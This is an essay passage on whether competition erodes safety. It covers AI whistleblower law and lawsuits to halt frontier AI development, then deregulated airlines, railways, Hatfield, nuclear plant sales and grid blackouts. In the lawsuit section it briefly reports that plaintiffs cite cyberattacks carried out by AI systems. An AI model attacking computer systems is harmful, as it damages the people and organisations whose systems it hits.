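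California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI whistleblowers. It forbids developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company of a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only staff whose job involves assessing or managing serious safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed a danger might have to rely on older laws, which mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and much of what is dangerous in AI may still be legal.

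Critics outside the companies have faced legal pressure too. In 2025, during its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of them, Encode, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home to deliver a subpoena for private messages about California's AI bill. He called it intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk's case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. A company may fairly ask whether a rival is paying its critics, but answering a subpoena is expensive for a small group even if it has nothing to hide.

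### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), Public Citizen and the other plaintiffs say the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. They cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity. They also say they have been harmed themselves because they had to divert resources from other work.

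California nonprofits are seeking a court order that would cover more capable AI systems and stop AI from conducting or directing research into such systems by itself, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond.

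The nonprofit plaintiffs are asking for far more than Diablo Canyon's intervenors could get from one hearing, and they have less to help them. To get a license, PG&E had to show that its plant met detailed federal rules. AI companies don't need a license, so the plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that developing these models is unlawful. Even if they lose, the case could reveal useful internal documents, provided it lasts long enough for the court to order the companies to produce them.

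State governments are suing as well. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, a request still pending in mid-November. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the pause. Pusateri also said that OpenAI wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company", which is reasonable because an order against OpenAI alone would give its rivals an advantage. The November suit would bind five of the main competitors, but not their rivals in China.

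## Safety after airlines and railways were opened to competition

In the late twentieth century, governments opened airlines and railways to competition by freeing prices, letting new companies in, or both, but they kept the safety rules. These industries therefore show what happens when companies compete under a safety regulator. They don't show what happens without one, which is how AI companies mostly compete.

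The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001), by Bier, Joosten and colleagues, is a useful survey of the early results. American states were opening their electricity markets, and the commission wanted to know how this might affect nuclear plants. Bier and colleagues studied American airlines, American railroads and British nuclear power, which had already been through similar changes. They read the published research and interviewed managers, union representatives and safety regulators. They did no statistical analysis of their own, and some companies were reluctant to discuss safety problems. The commission had also asked mainly about harmful effects, so the survey is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

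### American airlines after 1978

Until 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American air fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Between 1950 and 1974, it granted none of the 79 applications it received from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic services. It also gave struggling airlines first choice of the most profitable routes, and none had ever gone bankrupt. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended this protection, but the FAA went on regulating safety.

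The accident rate among major airlines fell from 5.3 per million departures in 1975–78 to 3.9 in 1979–89, according to FAA figures cited by Bier and colleagues. The fatal accident rate fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per million, though there were too few fatal accidents to rule out chance.

But flying had been getting safer for decades, so the harder question is whether it improved as fast as it would have under the old system. In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, Savage (1999) fitted a trend to the figures for 1960 to 1978 and extended it to the mid-1990s. Passenger deaths per mile stayed close to the trend until a run of bad crashes between 1994 and 1996. Accidents per departure stopped falling around 1980 and ended up well above the trend. The two measures differ partly because the average journey grew about 20% longer, which added miles without adding takeoffs and landings,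 where most of the danger is. In 2003, Savage found that a third measure, fatal accidents per departure, had stayed close to the old trend except around 1989 and 1990.

Accidents per departure fell by about 8% a year in the 1970s. If that had continued for twenty years, the rate would have dropped by more than 80%. Savage doubts that deregulation was the reason it did not continue. Jets and air traffic control had brought huge improvements in the 1960s and 1970s, and nothing comparable followed in the 1980s.

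### Maintenance, newcomers and missing inspectors

Competition can evidently lead airlines to cut some maintenance without reducing safety. Kennet studied the complete histories of 42 engines and found that airlines ran them longer between major overhauls after deregulation in 1978. The engines didn't fail in flight more often, and one type failed less often. Bier and colleagues suggest that airlines may previously have done more maintenance than they needed, and every overhaul is also a chance to make a mistake.

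Eastern Air Lines was short of money and fighting its unions, and had to pay a $9.5 million fine for maintenance violations in 1985 and 1986. It later admitted to some of the charges that its staff had falsified maintenance records. Nobody traced an accident to these violations, and Eastern's troubles had begun before deregulation.

Rapid growth also used up the supply of experienced pilots. In 1984, major airlines hired almost nobody with under 2,000 hours of flying time, but by 1986 such pilots made up 13% of their new hires. The rate of accidents from pilot error was twice as high in 1986–88 as in 1979–85, though still lower than before deregulation. Mergers also caused confusion. When Republic Airlines took over Airwest, all of Airwest's DC-9 pilots had to switch to Republic's procedures on a single day. After USAir absorbed two other airlines, its pilots deviated from the rules roughly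 twice as often, and the rate took about five years to come back down.

The evidence on new airlines is mixed. Barnett and Higgins estimated that between 1979 and 1986 a flight on a new jet airline was about twelve times as likely to kill a passenger as one on a long-established airline. Their estimate rested on three fatal accidents, one of them at World Airlines, which had flown charter jets for years. Kanafani and Keeler found no difference in safety between new and established airlines in 1982–85. But between 1990 and 1994, airlines with no more than five years' experience had 6.0 accidents per million departures, compared with 3.6 for established airlines. The extra accidents came after the first year, perhaps because fleets had grown faster than the organizations running them.

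Researchers also worried that financially weak airlines would be less safe. Rose had found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, but Savage points out that about three-quarters of Rose's data came from before deregulation, when richer airlines may have been quicker to buy safer jets. In a 1986 survey by the pilots' union, 10% of pilots said their airline frequently pressed them to fly when required equipment was out of order, and another 40% said it sometimes did. The union had reasons to criticize deregulation, but union loyalty alone does not easily explain why pilots at loss-making airlines were more likely than others to think safety had suffered.

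Savage thinks the country was "lucky" that no airline on the verge of collapse had a major fatal crash in the early 1980s. Earlier spending may instead have kept airlines safe, since an airline that bought good aircraft and trained its staff well in prosperous years may stay safe for some time after it stops doing either.

The FAA was losing staff as its work increased. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. In the mid-1980s, inspectors spent more than three-quarters of their time certifying new airlines, and the FAA admitted that routine inspections were "mostly left undone". Staffing began to recover in 1984, but the FAA did not concentrate on the riskiest companies. ValuJet, a new airline, had 40% more incidents than average through 1994, yet inspectors visited it about a third as often as other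 large new airlines. In 1996, one of its aircraft caught fire in flight and crashed near Miami.

Savage made a rough estimate of the total harm. New airlines flew about 145,000 departures a year. If their accident rate was 50% higher than that of established airlines, which had 17.7 deaths per million departures, the extra deaths came to:

0.145 × 17.7 × 0.5 = 1.3 a year

Similar calculations give 2.5 extra deaths a year for financially weak airlines and 5 to 8 for the small commuter airlines that replaced jets on some routes, which brings the total to 9 to 12 a year. Savage compares this with the 200 to 300 road deaths avoided each year because cheaper fares persuaded people to fly instead of driving. This is a very good result for travelers, but it is not evidence of the airlines' own reliability, and few dangerous industries draw their customers away from such a deadly alternative.

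### American freight railroads after 1980

The railroads' safety problems came before deregulation. The Interstate Commerce Commission had controlled freight prices since 1887, and it made railroads keep running branch lines long after the traffic had moved to trucks. By the late 1960s, many railroads were in financial trouble. They put off replacing track while introducing heavier freight cars, and rails began to break more often. In 1969, several tank cars ruptured, with disastrous results for people living beside the line.

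Congress dealt with railroad safety before prices. A 1970 law let the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) write safety rules. The FRA divided track into six categories, each with its own engineering standards and maximum speed, and hired inspectors who could penalize railroads for breaking the rules. Railroads gained the freedom to set prices mainly through the Staggers Act of 1980, which also made it easier to sell off unprofitable lines.

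The rate of collisions and derailments peaked in 1978 and had fallen to about a quarter of that level by the early 2000s, according to Savage. Part of the fall came from railroads running more trains straight through without sorting cars in yards, where most collisions and derailments happen. But this doesn't explain the whole fall, and accidents caused by bad track also fell by about three-quarters.

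Savage has no doubt that new track was the immediate cause of the decline in track accidents during the 1980s. Why railroads bought the track is less clear. Railroads said deregulation had finally given them the money. Regulators replied that the money had only let railroads do what inspectors had been telling them to do. Investment and inspections rose and fell together from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, so a statistician cannot tell from those years which mattered more.

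Inspections increased sharply after 1978, just as accidents started to fall, while investment did not jump until 1982. This timing is slight evidence that inspectors may deserve much of the credit for the first few years. After that, inspections and investment probably reinforced each other, since a bankrupt railroad can afford few of the repairs an inspector demands, and a rich railroad can spend its money on other things if no inspector demands repairs.

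Railroads improved their track but also cut their workforce by half. Bier and colleagues report that federal investigators later named fatigue and short staffing among the causes of major accidents, and that some people suspected railroads of underreporting safety problems.

### Britain sells its railway

The British government privatized British Rail, which had run both the track and the trains. From April 1994, it divided the railway into about 100 organizations. Train companies bid for contracts to run passenger services, and engineering firms bought the units that maintained the track. Railtrack owned the track, signals and stations, and investors bought its shares in 1996. Railtrack had shareholders to satisfy but no competitors, so what happened to the track is better evidence about the effects of the profit motive and outsourcing than about the effects of competition.

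In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, Evans (2007) asked how many accidents there would have been if British Rail had kept improving at its 1967–1993 pace. Evans also wrote the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), which gives the results for the nine or ten years after the break-up.

| | Expected from British Rail's trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a person hit by a train | 319 | 209 |
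| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 |
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 |
| Deaths in train collisions, derailments and overruns | 39.6 | 59 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly without deaths | 1,146 | 915 |

Every kind of accident was rarer than expected. The only figure in the table that was higher than expected is the number of deaths in train crashes, and that was because of a single accident. In October 1999, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit another, killing 31 people. Without that crash, there would have been 28 deaths, below the 39.6 expected.

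Evans finds no evidence that privatization made the railway less safe. This is convincing for the common accidents but much weaker for fatal train crashes. The estimated difference is 1.8 fewer fatal crashes than British Rail would have had, with a standard error of 5.0. Two standard errors either way gives a range from about 12 fewer crashes to about 8 more.

Some critics have argued that particular disasters would not have happened under British Rail. Evans finds this plausible for some of them, but notes that other accidents might have happened instead. Investigating the crashes that occurred cannot identify any that privatization may have prevented.

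### Hatfield

On October 17, 2000, an express train derailed near Hatfield, north of London, at 185 kilometers an hour. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. The rail had broken into pieces because passing wheels had made cracks grow in it, a process called rolling contact fatigue. British Rail's researchers had studied the problem in the 1970s, and a letter in December 1999 had warned that Railtrack's standards were not enough to guard against it.

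The official investigation blamed the maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, for failing to manage inspections and repairs, and Railtrack for failing to manage Balfour Beatty. Some of the people responsible for checking the work lacked the knowledge to judge it. One Railtrack quality manager, whose job description required excellent knowledge of railway engineering, told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety".

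This ignorance resulted from how the government had designed the industry. Railway Gazette reported that British Rail's maintenance systems and most of its engineering records went to the contractors. Railtrack kept few engineers because everyone assumed the contractors would make most decisions and monitor themselves. About a dozen main contractors then passed work to some 2,000 subcontractors, according to The Irish Times' *Railtrack fails to outsource its business*.

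Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* argues that the official investigation paid too little attention to how privatization had divided the railway among companies. How fast a rail cracks depends on the rail itself, the size and shape of the wheels, the suspension, and how hard trains brake and accelerate. At British Rail, one chairman was ultimately responsible for all of these, and every department could consult the same research center. After privatization, different companies controlled the wheels and the rails, and nobody below the Department for Transport was responsible for the whole system. Commercial contracts kept the companies' engineers from working out a compromise together.

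British Rail had never managed the contact between wheel and rail particularly well, according to Kemp, and it did not mention this kind of cracking when it ordered new trains. It had estimated that about 800 kilometers of track needed replacing each year, but replacement had been falling for some 15 years before Hatfield, according to the National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004). Privatization made an existing problem worse and left fewer people able to recognize it.

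Six months before the crash, the National Audit Office's *Ensuring that Railtrack maintain and renew the railway network* (2000) warned of a "potentially unsafe service" if Railtrack let the network decay. But the Office, which audits public spending, could not order repairs or know which rail would break.

### How average safety improved while the track got worse

Most railway deaths occur outside train crashes. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) lists the causes of fatal train collisions and derailments in Europe from 1990 to 2010. Failures of track, points or other infrastructure caused 23 of the 167 accidents with a known cause, or about 14%.

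Suppose a railway has 100 serious train accidents, 14 of them caused by infrastructure. If infrastructure accidents double to 28 while better signals and training cut the other 86 by 30%, to about 60, the total falls to 88. An analyst who looked only at the total would see an improvement and miss that the track had become twice as dangerous.

Neglected track can also carry trains for years before it breaks, so accident figures may be slow to reflect poor maintenance. After the Hatfield crash, Railtrack had to search the whole network urgently for similar cracks. Public Finance's *MPs give Railtrack a rough ride* (2000) reported that a committee of MPs said it was "hard to understand" why so many emergency repairs were necessary if the earlier maintenance had been adequate. The size of that repair program is better evidence of the track's condition than the accident figures are.

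### Back to public ownership

The repairs, penalties for missing performance targets and a modernization project that went over budget ruined Railtrack, which went into administration, a form of insolvency, in October 2001. A year later Network Rail, a company with government backing and no shareholders, took over. Basic records were still missing in June 2002, when members of the House of Lords asked whether the register of Railtrack's assets would be ready in time for the transfer (Hansard, 2002).

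In 2003, Network Rail decided to bring track maintenance back in-house. It replaced and ground more rail than either of its predecessors, at a much higher cost to taxpayers. In 2004, the National Audit Office expected spending in 2008–09 to still be 30% higher than before the Hatfield crash. The track is already publicly owned, and a law passed in 2024 is now bringing the passenger train companies into public ownership too. This change is too recent for accident figures to show any effect.

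The Hatfield crash destroyed Railtrack as a business. The risk of such a loss is about as strong a financial incentive as a company can have, but it didn't prevent the crash because Railtrack no longer had the expertise to see the danger. Public control doesn't guarantee safety either. In 2007, a train derailed at Grayrigg in northern England after Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, missed an inspection. SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment* reported that investigators found Network Rail had "an incomplete understanding" of part of its own points.

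### More inspectors, and steady progress

In all three industries, regulators ended up doing more. The FRA received its powers ten years before the Staggers Act. The British railway inspectorate had about 35 staff in the 1980s, 70 at privatization and 200 by 2006. The FAA did not expand its oversight at first and later had to rebuild. Savage concludes that stronger oversight can prevent a decline in safety, despite the real dangers of deregulation. The evidence fits this conclusion, but there is no comparison case of a country that opened an industry to competition and kept its regulator the same size.

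The troubles were also similar: inexperienced newcomers, rushed mergers, work handed to contractors, and knowledge lost when staff left. Most of these come from rapid change, so they may be worst in the first years and then fade. For this reason, railroad regulators in the United States and nuclear regulators in Britain began reviewing major reorganizations before companies carried them out.

The steady improvement of technology may have hidden some harm. Evans's expected figures include progress at the old pace, but not any acceleration. In Britain, drivers missing red signals used to cause about four fatal accidents a decade. After Ladbroke Grove, railways fitted equipment that stops such trains automatically, and by 2010 there had been no more of these accidents. Some of that benefit may have improved the figures for the last years of Evans's comparison. The decision to fit the equipment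 did not rest on the industry's own calculations, because the law required it even though it cost far more per life saved than the government usually accepts.

For airlines, extending the old trend may instead make deregulation look worse than it was, because progress may have slowed after 1980 for unrelated reasons. Although any of these comparisons could hide a modest harm, a large rise in ordinary accidents would be visible.

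### Why common accidents say little about rare disasters

In Britain between 1967 and 2003, the average fatal train crash killed four people, but three crashes killed more than 30 each. Such rare, severe crashes make future deaths hard to estimate. Evans analyzed 31 years of crashes in *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways*, but had to raise the estimate of future deaths after a single accident, the Ladbroke Grove crash, which happened while the paper was awaiting publication.

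A long period without fatal accidents can also be misleading, because the risk may have risen in the meantime. Britain's main lines had no fatal train collisions, derailments or overruns from 2008 to 2019, and Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, estimated their expected frequency at 0.17 a year. At that rate, the chance of having none in any five-year period is 43%. If the risk doubled, the chance would still be 18%. In August 2020, three months after Evans's paper appeared, a train derailed at Carmont in Scotland and three people died.

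Counting smaller events gives more data, but they may have different causes from serious accidents. A railway can stop passengers from falling off platforms without learning anything about cracks in its rails. Similarly, an AI company could reduce its chatbot's offensive answers every month and still not know whether the model would help someone build a weapon. Near misses are closer to the real danger, but, as in the hospital studies, the count depends on how willing staff are to report them, so Evans relied on accidents alone.

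Engineers can instead estimate how often each part of a system might fail and work out what would follow. Britain's rail industry has a model of this kind. It has consistently predicted more deaths in train crashes than Evans's figures based on past accidents, according to a summary from PACTS, a transport safety group. This may be because a model can include disasters that have not happened yet, though someone has to guess how likely they are.

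## Safety after electricity was opened to competition

Until the 1990s, most Americans bought electricity from a monopoly that owned the power stations and the wires and handled the billing. State commissions set its prices to cover its reasonable costs plus a return on its investment. Many states broke up this arrangement between 1995 and 2002, according to *The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring* (Borenstein and Bushnell, 2015). Independent companies could then build or buy power stations and sell the output at market prices, with no guarantee of recovering their costs. The federal government kept its nuclear safety rules.

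Slack was part of the reason electricity was opened to competition. In the early 1990s, much of the country had far more generating capacity than it needed, and customers paid for the idle plants through prices based on average cost. Large industrial customers saw that they would pay less in a market with so much spare capacity. The Berkeley researchers had worried that people looking for savings would treat backups as waste, and in this case those people were the large customers.

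### From guaranteed costs to market prices

According to *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011), a regulated utility had little financial reason to keep its reactor running. When the reactor stopped, the utility ran a more expensive power station instead, and the commission usually let it charge customers the difference. The commission rarely refused because it would have had to tell bad management from bad luck, and it did not want to seem to be pushing an unsafe plant to keep running. By the end of 1990, sixteen states had tied utilities' income to performance at a total of sixty reactors, including Diablo Canyon, which received a fixed price per kilowatt-hour. These schemes had mixed success.

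For a company that sells at market prices, a long shutdown is a disaster. Nuclear fuel cost about $7 for each megawatt-hour of electricity, which sold for about $60, and the company has to pay its staff whether or not the reactor is running. A plant with two reactors and 2,000 megawatts of capacity therefore takes in:

2,000 × $60 = $120,000 an hour

Once a power plant's construction has been paid for, most of its revenue is profit. A plant that runs 85% of the time instead of 80% is worth another $52 million a year.

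Utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, 36 of them between 1999 and 2002 and the other 12 by 2007. Davis and Wolfram compared these with the reactors that utilities kept and found that the sales were associated with a 10% rise in operating efficiency, mainly because reactors shut down less often and for shorter periods. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011) gives the rise as 10 percentage points. The extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion a year.

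The sold reactors had been poor performers, which complicates the comparison. Between 1996 and 1998, when the NRC cracked down on badly run plants, ten reactors were out of service for a year or more. Utilities later sold seven of the ten, including Millstone's two remaining reactors. A reactor that had just spent a year fixing its faults under NRC supervision would probably have run better under any owner. But Davis and Wolfram got similar results when they left these reactors out. Output from the sold reactors also kept rising during the 2000s, while output from the others stayed flat.

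*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) extended the comparison to nuclear plants around the world and found that the effect varied widely by country and that the gains were clearest in the United States and Canada. American plants also ran more reliably than those in some rich countries that had opened their markets earlier and further. So competition can't fully explain the American plants' reliability, and the American regulator or the industry's own inspectors may have contributed.

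### Whether the extra output cost safety

The new owners had a reason to keep their reactors running, and critics feared that they would also save money on safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) tested this using difference-in-differences, which compares sold and unsold reactors before and after each sale. For example, if unsafe events fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold reactors and from 0.9 to 0.7 at the others, the method attributes only 0.2 of the 0.4 fall to the sale. The fall of 0.2 at the unsold reactors estimates what would have happened anyway, perhaps because of better technology. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace. Hausman also adjusted for differences in technology and size.

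She used four measures of safety:

- Initiating events, which are unplanned changes in a reactor's power that show something has malfunctioned.
- Fires.
- Escalated enforcement actions, the NRC's response to more serious violations.
- The radiation that workers received.

All four fell at the sold reactors compared with the others, even though the sold reactors were running more. Hausman calls the individual estimates "noisy", because unsafe events are rare, but they held up when she changed the details of the calculation. Her explanation is that an owner selling at market prices loses profit for every day a safety incident closes the reactor, on top of paying for the repair. She thinks the new owners therefore improved their management and maintenance, which helped both output and safety. Utilities whose prices covered their costs had a weaker incentive to do so.

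Some of these measures depend on more than how carefully a plant is run. Workers receive much of their radiation during refueling and repairs, so shorter shutdowns can reduce it even if nobody takes more care. The number of enforcement actions depends partly on how strict the regulator is. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that Congress threatened the NRC in the 1990s, and that the NRC's fines and citations had dropped markedly by the end of the decade. If the NRC became more lenient with all plants, this would not bias Hausman's comparison, but it would make enforcement actions a poorer guide to the number of violations.

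An early draft of Davis and Wolfram's study gives some idea of how uncertain the results are. Automatic shutdowns, in which a safety system suddenly stops the reactor, averaged only 0.73 per reactor per year between 1999 and 2009. They became less common after a reactor was sold, and Davis and Wolfram could rule out a rise of more than 5%. But if the sales had made no difference, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they found about 9% of the time.

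Lei and Tsai (2019) rechecked the research on initiating events in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods, they found a much smaller and less significant effect. The effect was statistically insignificant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*, published in the same journal.

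The statistically insignificant result does not rule out a modest effect in either direction, because these events are so rare. But three-quarters of the sales were complete by the end of 2002, so if better management had made the reactors much safer, some improvement should have shown up before 2008. Lei and Tsai's correction does not address fires, enforcement or radiation. Overall, there is little reason to think that the sales made everyday safety worse, and only weak evidence that they improved it.

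Hausman acknowledges further limits to the result. She could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, so she had to assume that plants with fewer small incidents are also less likely to have a catastrophe. The assumption is reasonable, but at Davis-Besse acid ate a hole in the reactor lid without stopping the reactor. She also thinks that nuclear plants will always need strict safety rules, because limited liability gives their owners too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Her explanation for the result also depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants.

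The result may also not apply to a plant that is about to close. Suppose a $10 million repair would prevent breakdowns that cost $5 million a year. An owner who expects to run the plant for twenty more years will pay for the repair, but one who plans to close it in a year saves $5 million by skipping it. Several American reactors did close early in the 2010s because of cheap natural gas.

### Britain sells its newer reactors

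The British government had planned to sell its nuclear plants with the rest of the electricity industry around 1990, but withdrew them when their costs began to look alarming. According to Bier and colleagues' survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, two state-owned companies ran the reactors while the government sheltered them from the new market. In England and Wales, regional electricity companies had to buy all the nuclear power offered. A levy of about 10% on electricity from fossil fuels went to the state-owned Nuclear Electric and supplied over half its revenue in 1990. The government intended the money for waste and for dismantling old reactors, but only about 1% of it went toward dismantling.

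In 1996, the government sold the eight newer stations as a company called British Energy. The government kept the older ones because no buyer wanted to take on their cleanup costs.

British Energy promptly announced that it would cut its staff by a quarter. By 1999, the typical site with two gas-cooled reactors had about 400 people, down from about 750. The manager of the Sizewell B station told the researchers that when a company pays people to leave, the best ones sometimes go. Contractors took over more of the work, including some that affected safety.

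Splitting up the industry also split some of its sites between companies. At Sizewell, a fence now separated the newer reactor from the older one next door, which had a different owner. The two reactors had shared an emergency center and a fire brigade, and their owners now needed contracts to keep sharing them in an accident. A second fence cut off the switchyard, which belonged to the grid company, so in a blackout the reactor's staff would have to negotiate with it over their outside power supply.

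The Sizewell manager's account supports Hausman's explanation. He said an unplanned shutdown had become so expensive that managers now told staff to slow down: "We'd rather have the job done slowly but right." The researchers saw no sign of delayed maintenance when they toured the site. Their evidence came from a short visit and from managers who had good reason to praise the new system, but the reasoning is the same as in the American plants.

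British Energy's safety figures are hard to interpret. Between 1996–97 and 1997–98, automatic shutdowns fell slightly, from 2.8 to 2.7 per 7,000 hours of operation, but reportable abnormal events rose from 3.9 to 5.8 per station. The company thought the rise might be because staff no longer feared blame for reporting events. Fewer shutdowns also don't always mean better safety. At the Wylfa station in 1993, Nuclear Electric kept a reactor running after its safety had clearly deteriorated, though the company denied that money had influenced the decision.

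The regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, prepared for the sale much better than the FAA had prepared for airline competition. It decided that reorganization on this scale undermined the basis for the old licenses, so it made the companies apply for new ones at all 16 sites. Each company had to describe its future management and show how it would keep control during the transition. About 60 inspectors took part in the review, and they found no reason to refuse a license.

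The problems appeared later, first at Sellafield and Dounreay, where inspectors thought that job cuts and the use of contractors had gone too far. The state still owned both nuclear sites, so private ownership was evidently not the only cause. Regulators also worried that the industry was losing knowledge of how things worked and relying too much on overtime.

The inspectorate responded by adding license condition 36, which requires a company to analyze the safety effects of any significant change to its organization before making it. The regulator must also be satisfied with the company's plan. The company must be "an intelligent customer" of its contractors, which means keeping enough expertise to judge their work. Railtrack lacked this expertise before the Hatfield crash. The condition does not fix the number of staff, so a company can still save money if it can defend the savings. Breaking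 a British nuclear safety requirement can be a crime, which gives managers good reason to take the analysis seriously.

Bier and colleagues think the job cuts might have gone deeper without the subsidies, so the British case does not isolate the effects of competition. British Energy later had to operate without the levy. Electricity prices fell, the company ran out of money in 2002, and the government rescued it with a loan of several hundred million pounds.

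### Keeping the lights on in California

When a reactor's safety is in doubt, its operator can usually make it safer by shutting it down, but grid operators don't have that option because they have to match supply to demand from moment to moment. If they fail, power stations and lines disconnect to avoid damage, and a blackout may spread.

Pacific Gas and Electric's grid control was one of the Berkeley group's first cases. In 1998, California's reforms gave a new nonprofit, the California Independent System Operator, control of the high-voltage lines owned by the company and the state's other big private utilities. The utilities also sold many of their power stations. Staff who could once tell a colleague to start a generator now had to buy power from companies that wanted the highest price.

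Wholesale electricity prices soared in the summer of 2000 because the dams were short of water, natural gas was expensive, and some sellers manipulated the market. The utilities could not charge most customers more, so they sold power at a loss, and Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy in April 2001.

Emery Roe and Paul Schulman, working with the Dutch researchers Michel van Eeten and Mark de Bruijne, began interviewing and watching the operator's control room staff that year. They were struck by how little power people had lost. The rolling blackouts of 2001 occurred on a handful of days and totaled about an hour per household. In *High Reliability Management* (2008), Roe and Schulman credit the limited losses largely to the skill of the staff, who worked differently depending on how fast conditions were changing and how many options they had.

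| | Many options | Few options |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions are stable | "Just in case": keep large reserves and seldom need them | "Just this way": control demand by order, for example with planned blackouts |
| Conditions are changing fast | "Just in time": put together a solution as each problem arises | "Just for now": patch the immediate problem, knowing that the patch may cause another |

Under the old system, operators mostly worked with large reserves. During the crisis, they spent much of their time finding last-minute solutions or patching one problem after another. They phoned generating companies and neighboring grids to find power, and worked around overloaded lines. If a large generator failed on a hot afternoon, they might have only minutes to replace it, and the spare capacity they used would not be available for the next failure.

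This was expensive because an operator with minutes left before a blackout will pay almost any price, and sellers knew it. Eventually the utilities could no longer afford to buy power, so the state spent billions of dollars buying it instead. The work also exhausted the staff, and tired people who are improvising are more likely to make mistakes that others have to correct.

Roe and Schulman therefore don't recommend it as a way to run a grid. It depended on a small group of people with years of experience, and the new market's designers had paid little attention to their work. Success made the problem worse, because officials who saw the lights stay on could assume the system had more margin than it did. Each redesign of the market or its software could then move operators further from the situations they knew how to handle.

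The study covers one control room, and the researchers clearly admired the people in it, so Perrow's worry about researchers getting too close to their subjects applies here too. It also can't show how the old utilities would have coped with the same drought, but it follows a service that had lost some of its slack, which the original Berkeley research did not. The staff kept their habits, but reliability still became harder to maintain.

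The control room was also still protected from competition. Borenstein and Bushnell explain that independent system operators own no power stations, have no retail customers, and must put reliability first. Some critics complain that the operators care too little about cost. The operators bought from a competitive market, but no rival could take business from them by keeping a smaller reserve.

### Who caused the 2003 blackout

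On August 14, 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio spread through the northeastern United States and Ontario and left about 50 million people without power. Some blamed it partly on deregulation (*Fifteen Years Later*, Technology's Stories).

The main official inquiry, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), traced the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, the utility that also owned Davis-Besse. The alarm software in its control room failed soon after 2 p.m., and the operators did not realize it. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of its high-voltage lines failed after touching trees that the company had let grow too tall. None was carrying more than its rated load. Their power moved to other lines, which also failed. Soon after 4 p.m., the collapse spread far beyond Ohio within minutes.

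Some people argued at public meetings that restructuring was a major cause, because companies were now sending electricity over distances the grid's designers had never planned for. The task force did not accept this and concluded that the failure would not have happened, or would have stayed within FirstEnergy's area, if companies had followed the existing reliability rules. But it considered the relationship between competition and reliability important and complex, and asked for an independent study of it.

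Restructuring may also have contributed indirectly to the 2003 blackout. The Midwest's independent system operator was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy's part of the grid. The organization was new and lacked live data on some lines, and its software for detecting trouble was not working properly for most of the afternoon of the blackout. New airlines and hastily merged ones had similar problems in their early years.

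The rules that FirstEnergy broke were voluntary. The industry's own reliability council had written them after a blackout in 1965, and relied mainly on peer pressure to make companies obey. The council also investigated the 2003 blackout and found that several companies had violated its rules. The task force's first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory. Congress did so in 2005, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

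### If no one could close the plant

The 2003 blackout is good evidence that industry rules need binding law behind them, whatever part competition played. License condition 36 supports the same conclusion, since British companies had capable staff and a financial interest in reliable reactors, yet the regulator still thought they were cutting too many staff. California fits La Porte's view best, because the operators' skill mattered a great deal, but their organization also had no competitors and had orders to put reliability before cost.

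The sales of American reactors support the view that profit can reward reliability, at least for faults that stop production. Many dangerous faults don't. Suppose a backup pump has corroded and would cost $2 million to replace. The reactor earns just as much without it, so the owner may not bother. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an inspector will find the fault and close the 1,000-megawatt reactor for thirty days. The lost revenue would be:

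1,000 × $60 × 24 × 30 = $43 million

A 10% chance of losing $43 million costs $4.3 million on average, so the owner replaces the pump. Under the old pricing system, a utility might have passed much of that loss on to its customers. Where there is a regulator, competition can therefore make its threats more powerful.

If nobody could close the plant, an owner selling power in a competitive market would still work hard to prevent breakdowns, and output might stay just as high. But the owner would have much less reason to replace the backup pump. The number of initiating events might not change for years, because a broken backup causes no trouble until something else fails.

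## What competition does to AI companies' safety commitments

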